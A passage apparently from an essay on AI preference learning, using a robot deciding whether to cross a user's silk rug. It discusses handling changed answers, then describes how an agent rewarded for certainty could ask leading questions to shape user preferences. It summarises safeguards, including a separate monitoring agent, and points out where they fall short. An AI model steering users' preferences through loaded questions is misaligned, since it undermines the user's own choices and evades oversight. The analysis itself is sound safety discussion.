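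The robot also has to distinguish a change of mind from a slip. Suppose the user says A is better than B, then learns that the robot's wheels wear out silk and says B is better. If the robot multiplies the probabilities as usual, the two answers cancel out and the probability that the user minds the rug returns to 0.50. If it counts only the informed answer, the probability is 0.88.

More seriously, the agent can influence the preferences it is trying to learn. Expected information gain doesn't account for this, and an agent rewarded for becoming certain could benefit from asking leading questions. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that developing the objective together makes manipulation possible. They suggest that the user's preferences should prevail in any conflict, that the agent should announce every change to the objective, and that a separate monitoring agent should alert the user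 to changes the first agent didn't clearly communicate.

These safeguards would help more if the agent itself changed the objective than if a question led the user to change it. "Shall I take the quick way?" and "Shall I drive over your silk rug?" both ask about path A, but the user might well answer them differently.
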